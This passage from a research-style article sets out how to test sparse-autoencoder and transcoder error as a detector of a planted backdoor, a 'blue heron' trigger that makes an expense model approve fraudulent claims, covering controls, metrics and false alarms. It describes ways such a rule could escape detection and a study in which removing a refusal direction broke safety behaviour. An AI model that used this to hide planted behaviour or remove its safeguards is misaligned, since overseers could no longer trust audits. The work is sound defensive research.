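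The experimenters could have predicted the Gemma failure from a comparison they made before running the SAEs. On the same text, the average cosine similarity between the base and tuned models' activations (1 for identical directions) was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. This check takes little compute and can be run on any host. The table leaves out the fewer than 1% of activations with extreme magnitudes. SAEs reconstruct these so badly that they can dominate an average, so a planted test should report results with and without them.

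How well an SAE transfers to a tuned model also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) took SAEs trained on a base diffusion language model, which generates text differently from most language models, and applied them to its instruction-tuned version. The SAEs transferred well at five of the six layers tested, from the shallowest to layer 23. At layer 27, the deepest, they did clearly worse than SAEs trained on the tuned model. So a rise in error only in the last layers is weak evidence of planted computation unless it is absent from a sham-tuned control.

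Good transfer creates the opposite problem, because a dictionary that reconstructs the host model well may also reconstruct the planted computation. Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth, on which the base and chat models' activations differed substantially. The base SAEs still reconstructed the chat activations reasonably well, but only 10% to 50% of the entries active in either model were active in both. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing concepts.

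They then examined refusal, a behaviour that chat models have and base models lack. From the base dictionary for a Gemma model, they picked the 64 entries that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate the direction that controls refusal. The match was loose, with a cosine similarity of 0.51. But when they removed this approximate direction from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10%. Fine-tuning had installed a major behaviour largely through directions that the old dictionary already contained. A heron rule could also be learned largely through existing directions, and the clean arm would then give a low error on a working backdoor. Because the match was loose, part of the behaviour might still show up in the error. The 0.51 doesn't measure how much, because the 64 selected entries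 are not the SAE's full reconstruction.

### The audit arm

Here the experimenters train the dictionary on the host, using ordinary claims that don't mention blue herons. The dictionary now also learns whatever fine-tuning did to ordinary activations, so the general drop from the clean arm should mostly disappear. If the rule writes in a direction that nothing else uses, nothing in training would have led the dictionary to learn it, and the error should rise when the phrase first appears, as the anomaly detection proposal requires.

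The dictionary can still rebuild the rule from entries such as "receipt attached". It can also learn part of the rule by accident, because the host may run some of the computation even on claims without the phrase. If the rule has a two-part gate, a dictionary trained on claims from the Grey Heron may learn half of it. The unintended triggers that Hughes and colleagues found are more serious, because the training claims might contain one and set off the whole payload. The experimenters should first run the host on the training data and remove any claims on which it misbehaves. They should also keep some near-misses out of training for later tests.

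Planted rules that are always active need different treatment. In *Pando*, for example, every input uses the planted car-buying rule, so a dictionary trained on the host can learn the rule from all of its training data. A low error is then weak evidence that anyone understands the rule. For such plants, the clean arm tests whether the change is visible, and the audit arm tests whether the dictionary has learned something that a person could find.

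In a real audit, auditors who don't know the trigger can't exclude it from the dictionary's training data. A large sample of claims might contain the phrase a few times, and whether the dictionary learns it depends on how often it appears.

### The informed arm

Suppose an entry for the planted direction would remove an error of 3.4 on each heron claim. SAEs are usually trained on squared error, which the entry would reduce by 3.4² = 11.56 per heron claim. If the phrase appears in one claim in a million, that averages about 0.000012 per claim. Another possible entry might remove an error of 0.4 on one claim in a thousand, which averages 0.4² / 1,000 = 0.00016, about 14 times as much. A dictionary with room for only one more entry would therefore have a lower average squared error with the second entry, unless the phrase appeared more than about once in 72,000 claims.

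The experimenters in the informed arm can therefore vary the share of trigger inputs in the training data and see how the error changes. If the error falls as the share rises, the audit dictionary had too few examples. If it stays high even when heron claims are common, this type of replacement can't represent the computation.

A low error in this arm may be a success, because the planted computation is now in the part of the explanation that a person can inspect. Someone still has to recognise it, though, which is far from guaranteed. The dictionaries in *Feature Drift* have 65,536 entries each, and someone would have to find the right entry and understand it. Its most active examples would include several claims about blue herons, so a hurried reader might label it "birds", which would be accurate but leave out the fraud.

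Such an entry doesn't prove that the dictionary learned the planted rule, either. A dictionary trained on the clean twin with the same heron claims may also learn an entry for the phrase, because the words keep appearing together. To tell whether an entry represents the rule or only the phrase, the experimenters can switch it off while the host processes a heron claim. If the host goes back to rejecting absurd expenses, the entry represents the rule. To test recognition fairly, the experimenters could give a reader the entries from both dictionaries, without saying which model is which, and ask the reader to identify the planted rule.

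### Controls

The clean twin, which shows how much error ordinary and odd claims cause without a planted rule, must come from the same training run as the host and have the same architecture. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) trained small transformers from different random starting points and applied an SAE from one of them to the rest. The explained variance was negative at every internal site and fell as low as −6.56 with a larger dictionary. The same SAE explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in random noise with a matching mean and covariance. The models had learned similar structures but rotated them differently, so the directions in one model's dictionary did not line up with those in another model, and a twin from a separate training run would make the clean arm useless for the same reason.

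The sham-tuned control removes the effect of further training itself. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They compared a mathematics model with a version trained further on long chains of reasoning. They kept the original model's feed-forward blocks and trained small transcoders, called adapters, to supply only what the further training had changed. A language model sorted a sample of the adapters' features by the text that activated them. About 48% looked like features of any language model, 37% concerned technical subjects, and only 8.6% related directly to reasoning. The sorting is rough, but if most of what changes in a model has little to do with the intended behaviour, most of the error in the clean arm may have little to do with it too.

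The sham's training data should be as close to the host's as possible. If the host was trained on thousands of claims containing "blue heron" and the sham on none, the host may represent the phrase differently just because it appeared often in training. A better sham is trained on the same claims with the correct answers.

Running the host without the trigger keeps the weights and dictionary the same, so comparing against that run removes any shift that affects the host on all inputs. Suppose the host's error is 0.40 on heron claims and 0.15 on ordinary ones, and the sham's is 0.18 and 0.12. The error rises by 0.25 in the host and by 0.06 in the sham. Neither general training damage nor the oddness of the phrase can by itself explain the difference of 0.19.

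However, the host might have become worse at handling anything unusual. The last control is therefore a set of unusual but harmless claims, such as ones with typos or rare place names, which the experimenters run through both the host and the sham. If a detector responds to these as much as to herons, it has not found the backdoor. SAEs can react strongly to harmless novelty. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained an SAE on the activations of single tokens. Its error, relative to the size of the activations, was 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. This is an extreme case, because the SAE would not be given an average in normal use. But both figures come from the same set of conversations, so dangerous content can't explain the rise. *At the Edge of Understanding*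 (2026) uses SAE-based scores to rank text with typos by how far it departs from the training data.

In the audit and informed arms, the host and its controls each need their own dictionary, which adds another source of variation. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tried to translate between dictionaries trained from different random seeds. On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy, the translation scored 0.25 when one feature replaced each original and 0.57 when up to 32 did. Totals may vary less than individual features, since *At the Edge of Understanding* got nearly identical overall results from SAEs with three different starting points. But a rare feature for the heron rule could easily appear in one dictionary and not in another. Experimenters should train several dictionaries per model and check that the difference between host and sham is larger than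 the spread among each model's dictionaries.

They should also train all the dictionaries in the same way. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short final stage, which trains an SAE to preserve the model's outputs as well as its activations, cuts the added loss by 20% to 50%. Some of the ordinary error therefore comes from how the SAE was trained, not from anything hard to explain in the model. If only the sham's dictionary gets this final stage, the difference in training will make the host look suspicious.

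### Replacing one layer or all of them

Replacing a single block gives a clean measurement because the block's input still comes from the original host, but it can miss the planted computation. If the heron rule is in block 12 and the experimenters replace block 8, the host's own block 12 still approves the claims. Replacing every block removes the need to guess where the rule is, but each replacement after the first receives the flawed output of the earlier ones.

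At each layer, the gap between the replacement's activations and the real ones is the sum of three parts: the gap from earlier layers, the error added by that layer's replacement, and the change the earlier gap would cause in the real layer's output. Suppose there are 20 layers and each adds an error of size 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions and have no further effect, the final gap is about √20, or 4.5. If they all point the same way, it is 20. If each layer also enlarges the existing gap by 10%, it is (1.1²⁰ − 1) / 0.1, or about 57. Layers can also shrink the gap, so researchers have to measure its final size. A planted rule that changes the activations by 3 would stand out against an error of 1 in one layer, but a gap of 57 could hide it.

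In practice, whole-model replacements often fail to match the original model's output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of that work, the largest version's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. A test that flagged every disagreement would therefore flag half of the prompts.

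A replacement tends to preserve the broad pattern of the original model's output. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 feed-forward blocks of an image generator and compared the pictures from before and after. The replacement kept the composition, the placement of objects and the style, and its errors were mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. A planted rule about one rare phrase is more like a small object than the overall composition, so its loss could be hard to distinguish from ordinary losses of detail.

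Some replacements score much higher because they take more from the original model. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report that their transcoder replacement for a small Qwen model matched its top token 98.7% of the time. The replacement reused the attention patterns from the original model's run, along with the factors that rescale its activations. This is useful because, as the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* explains, holding attention fixed makes the direct connections between transcoder features linear and much easier to trace. In a planted test, though, it gives the replacement part of the trigger detection. Attention carries the information that the previous token was "blue" to the token "heron", so a replacement that reuses the host's attention patterns does not have to work out that step itself.

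Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that a local replacement model adds the reconstruction error back at each layer to preserve the original outputs, whereas a full replacement model leaves the error out. The local version will always approve the heron claim, because this correction contains whatever the transcoders missed. Its agreement with the host is therefore no evidence of completeness, and the experimenters should examine the corrections themselves.

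Hu and colleagues tested how errors build up by replacing different subsets of the 28 layers in their reasoning model. Replacing only some layers always disturbed the output less than replacing all of them, and the disturbance shrank steadily as they kept more of the original layers. They had trained the adapters to work alongside original layers as well as each other. Without the training alongside original layers, activation errors stayed low but partial replacements disturbed the output substantially more. When replacements are trained only with each other, a later one can learn to compensate for an earlier one's errors, so the layer with the largest error may not be the one that contains the planted computation.

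Their baseline also shows why replacing only the feed-forward blocks can mislead in the clean arm. They put the original model's feed-forward blocks into the reasoning model and kept everything else. This hybrid's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's at 28.5% of positions, compared with 39.2% for the original model as a whole. The hybrid was closer because it kept the reasoning model's other parts, mainly attention. In a host with a backdoor, those parts could carry some of the planted rule into the replacement.

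## Measuring the unexplained error against a clean model's level

The experimenters have to use the same measure of unexplained error on the host, the clean twin and the sham-tuned control to compare them. They can choose from several measures, and a planted rule can raise one sharply while barely changing another.

### Error in the activations

The most direct measure compares an activation x with the SAE's reconstruction of it, SAE(x). The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

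FVU = average of ‖x − SAE(x)‖² ÷ average of ‖x − m‖²,

where m is the average activation and ‖ ‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries. An SAE that returned the average activation every time would have an FVU of 1, and a perfect one would have an FVU of 0. Clean models are usually well above 0. In *Circuit Tracing*, a similar normalized error was about 11.5% for the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest one on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

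Suppose the expense model's activations have a total variance of 4 and the SAE's average squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, which gives an FVU of 4%. On a claim that mentions a blue heron, the rule adds 3 in a direction that the dictionary lacks, so the squared error is 3.4² = 11.56, about 72 times the average. But if only one claim in 100,000 mentions a blue heron, the FVU over all claims rises from 4% to about 4.003%.

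The experimenters can report triggered claims separately, but they should divide every group's squared error by the same variance. Activations at the word "heron" may be much alike, with a variance of only 0.2. Dividing an ordinary squared error of 0.16 by that variance would give an FVU of 80% on heron claims in both the host and the clean twin, even though the SAE reconstructs these claims as well as any others.

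FVU also counts every direction equally. An error of 3.4 may have no effect on the answer if it lies in a direction that the later layers never use, while an error of 0.4 in another direction may change it. A jump in FVU on heron claims therefore shows that the SAE is missing something, but not that the missing part affects the decision. FVU also stays low if the dictionary can rebuild the planted change from existing entries, as with the push along "receipt attached".

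### Loss recovered

To find out whether the error affects the model's predictions, researchers insert the reconstruction and let the model finish. They often report the result as

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_replaced) ÷ (L_ablated − L_original).

L_original is the model's normal loss, L_replaced is its loss with the reconstruction inserted, and L_ablated is its loss with the activation removed, for example by setting it to zero. If L_original is 2.5, L_replaced is 2.6 and L_ablated is 12.5, ablation raises the loss by 10 and the SAE recovers 12.5 − 2.6 = 9.9 of that, or 99%.

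That figure depends heavily on the ablation. If a gentler ablation raised the loss only to 3.5, the same SAE would recover 0.9 ÷ 1, or 90%. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives the example of a part of a network that has the same non-zero output on every input in the test set. Setting that output to zero will probably do a lot of damage, while swapping in the output from another of those inputs changes nothing.

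The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* uses a different baseline for "% of loss explained". It measures the loss after shuffling the correct labels so that they no longer match the model's predictions, which is higher than the loss from a well-calibrated guess with no information. The resulting percentage can be negative or exceed 100%, and the appendix calls it "not very meaningful as a fraction". Because the same network can score differently in studies that use different baselines, researchers running a planted test should publish the three losses as well as the percentage.

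Averaging hides rare failures here too. Suppose the replacement's loss is 3 nats higher than usual on one token in 100,000. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms.) The average loss rises by 3 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00003, and dividing by the range of 10 gives 0.000003. The score falls by 0.0003 percentage points, from 99% to 98.9997%. Nobody would notice this drop, because two random samples of test text would probably differ by more.

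The score can even improve when a replacement leaves out the misbehaviour, as in the earlier example with 10,000 claims. On one absurd heron claim, the host might give "approve" a probability of 0.98 and "reject" 0.02, while a replacement without the rule gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The correct answer is "reject", so the host's loss is −ln 0.02 = 3.91 nats and the replacement's is −ln 0.95 = 0.05 nats. Dropping the planted rule cuts the loss on this claim by 3.86 nats, and a larger test set would not change that.

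### Distance from the host's own output

The experimenters should therefore compare the replacement with the host's own output. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the host gives each possible next token y the probability P(y) and the replacement gives it Q(y), then

KL = sum over y of P(y) × ln[P(y) ÷ Q(y)].

It is never negative, and it is zero when the two agree on every token. For the heron claim above, it is 0.98 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.05) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 ÷ 0.95) = 2.84 nats. The missing rule now counts as a large error, whichever answer is correct.

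KL also picks up differences that the loss leaves out. Ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, so two outputs can have the same loss but assign different probabilities to the other tokens. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix still argues for the average loss, because if noise drives some of a model's behaviour, anyone who compares full output distributions has to explain the noise as well. They would even have to explain the outputs of a randomly initialized model that does "nothing interesting".

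That is a good reason not to demand a KL of zero, but it matters less in a planted test. The clean twin and the sham have similar noise to the host, so the experimenters can look for the extra divergence on triggered claims without having to explain the rest.

KL can still miss a planted rule if the test inputs are badly chosen. On an honest claim for a taxi to the Blue Heron restaurant, the host may approve because of the phrase and the replacement because of the receipt. The KL is then close to zero even though the replacement lacks the rule. The experimenters need triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour differs from the ordinary answer.

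With longer outputs, they also have to choose the text on which to compare the models. If the host writes a page of reasoning before it approves the claim, the planted behaviour may start forty tokens after the trigger, so comparing the models only at the next token would miss it. Comparing them along a prewritten harmless answer might also miss it, because the host may return to normal once its previous words look normal. It is safer to let the host write its own answer and measure the KL at each token.

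Some researchers report only how often the original model and its replacement have the same most likely token. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, for example, reports 50% agreement, but only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The researchers wanted to leave out easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. A planted test should not keep only correct predictions, because the host is wrong when it approves an absurd claim, and those are the cases of interest.

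In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the small part of a model's network that best approximates its full output. They found that a small part, mostly in the early layers, could reproduce the most likely tokens in the output distribution. A replacement could therefore match the host's top token on nearly every ordinary claim and still lack most of what the later layers do.

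### Error nodes and attribution graphs

FVU and KL measure how much error there is, but not how it reaches the answer. *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs, which trace this for one prompt at a time. A graph has nodes for the prompt's token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens when they enter the model), the active transcoder features, and the likely next tokens. It also has error nodes, which represent the part of a feed-forward block's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. An error node feeds into later nodes but has no inputs of its own, so a path traced back from the answer ends when it reaches one.

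To measure how often this happens, the researchers replace the strength of every edge with its absolute value, then scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting table A. The influence along all paths, of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The replacement score is the total influence in B of the embedding nodes on the output nodes, weighted by the probability of each output. Every path back from the output ends at an embedding or an error node, so this score is the share of influence that someone can trace all the way to the prompt.

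The completeness score is more lenient. For each node that receives input, it measures the share of that input that comes from features and embeddings rather than errors. It then averages these shares, weighting each by the node's influence on the output.

Suppose the output "approve" gets 80% of its input from one feature, "receipt attached", and 20% from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from the words of the claim and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score gives the output's share of 0.8 a weight of 1 and the feature's share of 0.5 a weight of 0.8, so it is (0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 1.8 = 0.67. On a heron claim where the first error node supplies 70% of the input to "approve", the replacement score falls to 0.15 and the completeness score to 0.35.

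The two scores can also diverge in practice. On one example prompt, graphs from the cross-layer transcoder and from ordinary per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Longer chains explain at least part of such gaps, because each step is another chance to run into an error. So if a model has the same error at each step, a rule that takes many steps will get a lower replacement score than one that takes few.

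Researchers usually prune a graph before reading it, and they count the pruned nodes as error. In one example, pruning a graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.58. The experimenters should use unpruned graphs for the host and its controls. Otherwise, a difference in scores may come from how much they pruned rather than from what the transcoder missed.

The graph also reuses the original run's attention patterns, so the scores don't measure how the model computed those patterns. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it didn't show how the model had selected that option. This gap did not appear as an error node because error nodes cover only the feed-forward blocks.

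Scores can also fall sharply even when nothing has been planted. The researchers gave the model a scrambled request to write malware, which it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. This did not surprise them, because the prompt was unlike typical text. A trigger as strange as this prompt could lower the scores just as much in a clean twin.

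Other researchers use "completeness" for a different property, that a circuit contains every part of the model used for a task. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives a formula for it from Wang and others. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, K any group of parts within the circuit, and F the performance on the task. The incompleteness score is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

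and it should be small for every choice of K. Suppose the host has two separate heron detectors, either of which is enough to approve a claim, and the researchers have found only one. The circuit then behaves just like the host. But if they remove the detector they know about from both, the circuit rejects the claim and the host still approves it. This test can reveal a backup that agreement on outputs would miss. The difficulty is the number of groups to try, which is over a million for a circuit with only 20 parts.

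### Scoring claims one at a time

The experimenters can avoid diluting the signal by scoring each claim separately, as the company would also have to do when using an alarm. They then need to count the false alarms.

Suppose one claim in 100,000 contains the trigger and the alarm always catches it. The company sets the threshold so that only 0.1% of ordinary claims set off the alarm. Then 100,000 claims will produce one true alarm and about 100 false ones, so a claim that sets off the alarm has about a 1% chance of being fraudulent. The company might be willing to check 100 claims to find one fraud. But at the same rate, a chatbot that answers a billion prompts a day would have about a million false alarms.

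The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001% for there to be only one false alarm per true alarm. If there are no false alarms in n ordinary claims, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. To confirm a rate of 0.001%, the experimenters would therefore need about 300,000 ordinary claims without a false alarm.

The result also depends on how the experimenters combine the errors at each token in a claim. If the planted rule raises the error at one token in a claim of 200, averaging over the tokens shrinks the signal by a factor of 200. Taking the largest error keeps the signal but gives every claim 200 chances to produce a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token, about 18% of ordinary claims would produce one if the tokens were independent. The experimenters therefore have to set the threshold using whole ordinary claims,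 scored the same way as the triggered ones.

Percentages such as loss recovered can also be misleading for single inputs, because the denominator can be close to zero. For example, experiments on the model Gemma 2 2B tested whether a circuit of about 1,000 nodes could choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate…". The circuit's average score over all prompts was 0.83, on a scale where 1 matches the full model. When the experimenters kept only the prompts on which the full model clearly preferred the right verb, the average fell to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. For single claims, KL or the plain squared error is safer.

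In the planted test, the experimenters know the trigger and can run a thousand heron claims, so the trigger's rarity in use need not limit their sample. A good measure to report is the share of triggered claims that the alarm catches at a stated false-alarm rate on harmless claims, including unusual ones. This shows how well the error separates triggered claims from harmless ones, regardless of how rare the trigger is.

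### What a clean model's error contains

The error on ordinary claims has a lot of structure even when nobody has planted anything, so the experimenters can't treat every pattern in it as suspicious. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict SAE errors from the activations. They studied 329 SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations from ordinary text for each test.

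They first fitted a linear formula to predict the size of the SAE's error from the activation. They report in their summary that such formulas predict over 90% of the variation in size, but their detailed results range from 70% to 95%, with a steep drop in the last few layers. Predicting the whole error vector, including its direction, was harder. They could predict between 15% and 72% of it, depending on the SAE, and about half overall.

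In a planted test, experimenters can use this regularity by fitting the formula on ordinary claims and looking for claims whose error is larger than it predicts. If the formula explains 90% of the variance in error size, the standard deviation of what remains is √0.1, or about 0.32, times the original. A rise of one original standard deviation above the prediction, which would hardly stand out without the formula, is then about three times the remaining standard deviation. If the formula explains only 70%, the same rise is about 1.8 times the remaining standard deviation.

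For this to work, the experimenters have to keep triggered claims out of the data used to fit the formula. If the heron rule writes in a direction that the dictionary lacks, its error is the part of the activation in that direction, which a linear formula can predict. If the data included heron claims, the fitted formula would predict the extra error, and those claims would look normal. The experimenters should also test the formula on near-misses, because a formula fitted to ordinary claims may fail on unusual ones.

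Engels and colleagues split the error into the part they could predict linearly and the rest, which they called nonlinear error. They suspected that the linear part contains many features the SAE has not learned, while the nonlinear part is mostly something else. To check, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its features were about five percentage points easier to interpret. These modest differences support the distinction but don't show that it is sharp. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so experimenters can't dismiss either as harmless.

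A larger dictionary would not remove this background. Engels and colleagues found that larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed about constant as the dictionaries grew, as long as they used the same number of entries per token. If that trend continues, the clean twin will always have some error at these layers, and the host's error will have to exceed it.

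The error also affects the output more than its size would suggest. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gurnee that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction raises the loss more than moving the activation equally far in a random direction. In GPT-2 small, the KL divergence from residual-stream SAEs was about 2 to 4.5 times that from random errors of the same size. Taken alone, this might suggest that the SAEs leave out something especially important.

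Two follow-up studies offer a less alarming explanation. Engels and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when the researchers moved the activation along the difference between two real activations rather than in a completely random direction. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 numbers, so a random error of size 1 typically moves the activation by only about 0.04 along any one direction that the later layers use. Most of the error is in directions to which the model hardly responds. Differences between real activations, and apparently SAE errors too, lie in directions that the model does use.

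If an experimenter compared the host's error with random noise, the error would therefore seem suspiciously harmful even if nothing had been planted. The experimenter has to compare it instead with the error of the twin or the sham, which lies in similar directions.

In later experiments on the verb task in Gemma 2 2B, researchers replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their average values in all but the last two layers. The model's score fell to 0.13. It rose to roughly 0.8 when they also restored the normal values of about 25 dictionary entries around layers 18 and 19. One plausible explanation is that the errors in earlier layers carry intermediate results, which the model uses to compute those later entries. These results are preliminary and cover one task, and the researchers could not rule out other explanations. But if a clean model does part of its grammatical computation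 in the error, finding that the host's error affects its answers is no evidence of a backdoor.

### Putting the error back

Because the errors matter so much, researchers often add them back. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, a study of prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They trained transcoders with 4,096 features for each layer of Llama-2-7B-chat, and measured the KL divergence between the reconstructed model's output and the original's. On 10 samples, the mean was 46.96 without error nodes (standard deviation 18.32) and 0.0014 with them (0.0009).

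Wagle and colleagues conclude that error nodes are necessary for a faithful approximation. Their figures are also evidence that the transcoders had captured very little that could work by itself. Llama 2 chooses among 32,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a KL of at most ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats. The version without error nodes had a KL of 46.96, which is much further from the original model than uniform guessing. Nobody could use this version to look for a planted rule, because its output would be badly wrong on every prompt. One likely reason for the poor result is that the dictionaries were too small. By comparison, the largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer model had ten million features, or almost 600,000 per layer.

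The 0.0014, on the other hand, is no credit to the transcoders, just as a local replacement model's agreement with the host is no evidence of completeness. Adding the error back gives

SAE(x) + [x − SAE(x)] = x,

whatever the SAE has learned. Even an SAE with an empty dictionary, which always returned zero, would pass this check, because its error would be the entire activation.

The Anthropic researchers note that adding the errors back to the model behind their graphs makes its outputs match the original model's exactly on the prompt in question, but the two models may still compute those outputs differently. To check, they changed activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared difference was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following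 layers.

Experimenters can learn more by keeping the explained part of an activation and adding the error from a different, randomly chosen input. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix describes this swap as a way to test a claim that part of an activation does not matter. The swap should make little difference on average if the error is unstructured, but it will reduce the model's performance if the model does something that depends on the particular error.

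For a heron claim, this means adding the error from an ordinary claim to the SAE's reconstruction. The later layers then receive an error of normal size that contains nothing specific to herons. The table shows how the host should answer in three simplified cases.

| What the later layers receive | The rule is in the error | The rule is in the reconstruction | The rule is in the reconstruction, but the model fails without some normal error |
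|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | Reject | Approve | Unreliable |
| Reconstruction and its own error | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Reconstruction and an ordinary claim's error | Reject | Approve | Approve |

The middle row is the same in every case, so restoring the error doesn't show where the rule is. The last row does, and it also separates a missing rule from general damage, which might look the same in a test with the reconstruction alone. The result will be harder to interpret if the rule is split between the reconstruction and the error, or if the borrowed error doesn't fit the rest of the activation. The experimenters should therefore borrow errors from many ordinary claims and repeat the procedure on the sham.

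Finding the layer that carries the rule takes more care, because testing one layer at a time can mislead. Suppose the transcoders miss one piece of the heron rule in layer 5 and another in layer 12, and the host needs both to approve the claim. If the experimenters start with every block replaced and restore only one layer's error, the model still rejects the claim, so neither layer seems to matter. If they start with the intact host and remove either layer's error, the model also rejects the claim, so both layers seem essential. When either piece is enough by itself, the model approves the claim in both tests, so both layers seem to matter in the first test and neither does in the second.

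*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines these two kinds of intervention, called denoising and noising, to work out whether the parts of a circuit act as AND gates, OR gates or simple sums. The same combination suits the errors in a planted test, because restoring them alone could miss a rule that needs two layers, and removing them alone could miss a rule that has a backup.

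## Tests that use sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary can expose a planted rule in two ways. Its error can rise when the trigger appears, or one of its entries can activate with the trigger and be found by someone inspecting the entries. When one method works, the other often fails, because a dictionary with an entry for the rule leaves little error.

Nearly all the published experiments are about entries. The clearest success for the error is an older one, on images.

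### Trojaned image classifiers

*CLEANN* (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020) presents a defence for people who buy an image classifier from someone they don't trust. One test network recognises road signs, but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a small white square appears in the corner of the picture. In this test, the buyer has 430 harmless, unlabelled pictures and doesn't know whether the network contains a trojan.

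The buyer runs these pictures through the network and records the activations just before the final layer. The buyer uses the recordings themselves as dictionary entries, starting with a few chosen at random and adding more, favouring those that the current dictionary reconstructs badly. For each new picture, an algorithm picks entries one at a time, taking the one that best fits what is still unexplained, and stops after 50 or 80. If the remaining error differs too much from the errors on harmless pictures, the buyer treats the picture as trojaned.

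A parallel check applies the same idea to the picture itself. It splits the picture into small patches, converts each patch to frequencies, and masks those that a second dictionary reconstructs poorly.

Javaheripi and colleagues set the threshold with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can fall far from its average. If d numbers describe the error on a patch and the threshold on its distance from the average is ε², roughly d/ε² of harmless patches at most will exceed it. A picture counts as trojaned if any of its K × K patches does, so

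false-alarm rate ≤ 1 − (1 − d/ε²)^(K × K).

Keeping the rate below 5% for a picture with 64 patches requires a limit of about 0.08% per patch. The guarantee covers only pictures that resemble the buyer's harmless sample, not unusual harmless ones.

The table shows the results. Attack success is the share of triggered pictures that get the attacker's answer.

| Pictures and trigger | Attack success, undefended → defended | Accuracy lost on harmless pictures | Triggered pictures given the right label |
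|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, white square | 100% → 0% | 0.1 points | 98.7% |
| Road signs, white square | 99.4% → 0% | 0.0 points | 94.7% |
| Road signs, Firefox logo | 99.8% → 1.7% | 0.4 points | 83.5% |
| Faces, coloured square | 93.5% → 0% | 0.8 points | 70.1% |
| Faces, watermark | 58.6% → 0% | 2.0 points | 41.4% |

The last column is the most interesting for the planted test. The defended network's final layers receive the reconstruction instead of the real activations, and they often give the right answer. This should happen if the trigger's effect is in the error, but masking the patch could also cause it.

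But these results don't show that the error detects a hidden rule. The check on patches never uses the classifier, so it would mask the same white square even if the classifier had no hidden rule. The check on activations does use the classifier, but the results combine both checks and include no comparison with a matching classifier that lacks the rule. A white square on a road sign is also unusual input for any network, and that alone could make the error high. A trigger made of ordinary words would be harder to catch this way.

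### What a good score can leave out

With a real network, nobody can list everything the dictionary should have found. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by making up the activations themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, called them features, and built each activation as

x = sum over i of bᵢ × cᵢ × fᵢ.

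Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength, usually close to 1. The tests used two sets of feature probabilities. In one, every feature is active with probability 0.00625, which gives 20 active features on average. In the other, the probabilities range from 10^−5.5 (about one activation in 316,000) to 10^−1.2 (about one in 16), spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This also gives about 20 active features on average, but a few features are common and many are very rare, as in real language models.

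They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, each with the correct settings of 3,200 entries and 20 active at a time. TopK keeps the 20 strongest entries for each activation. BatchTopK keeps 20 on average over a batch, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest dictionary entry.

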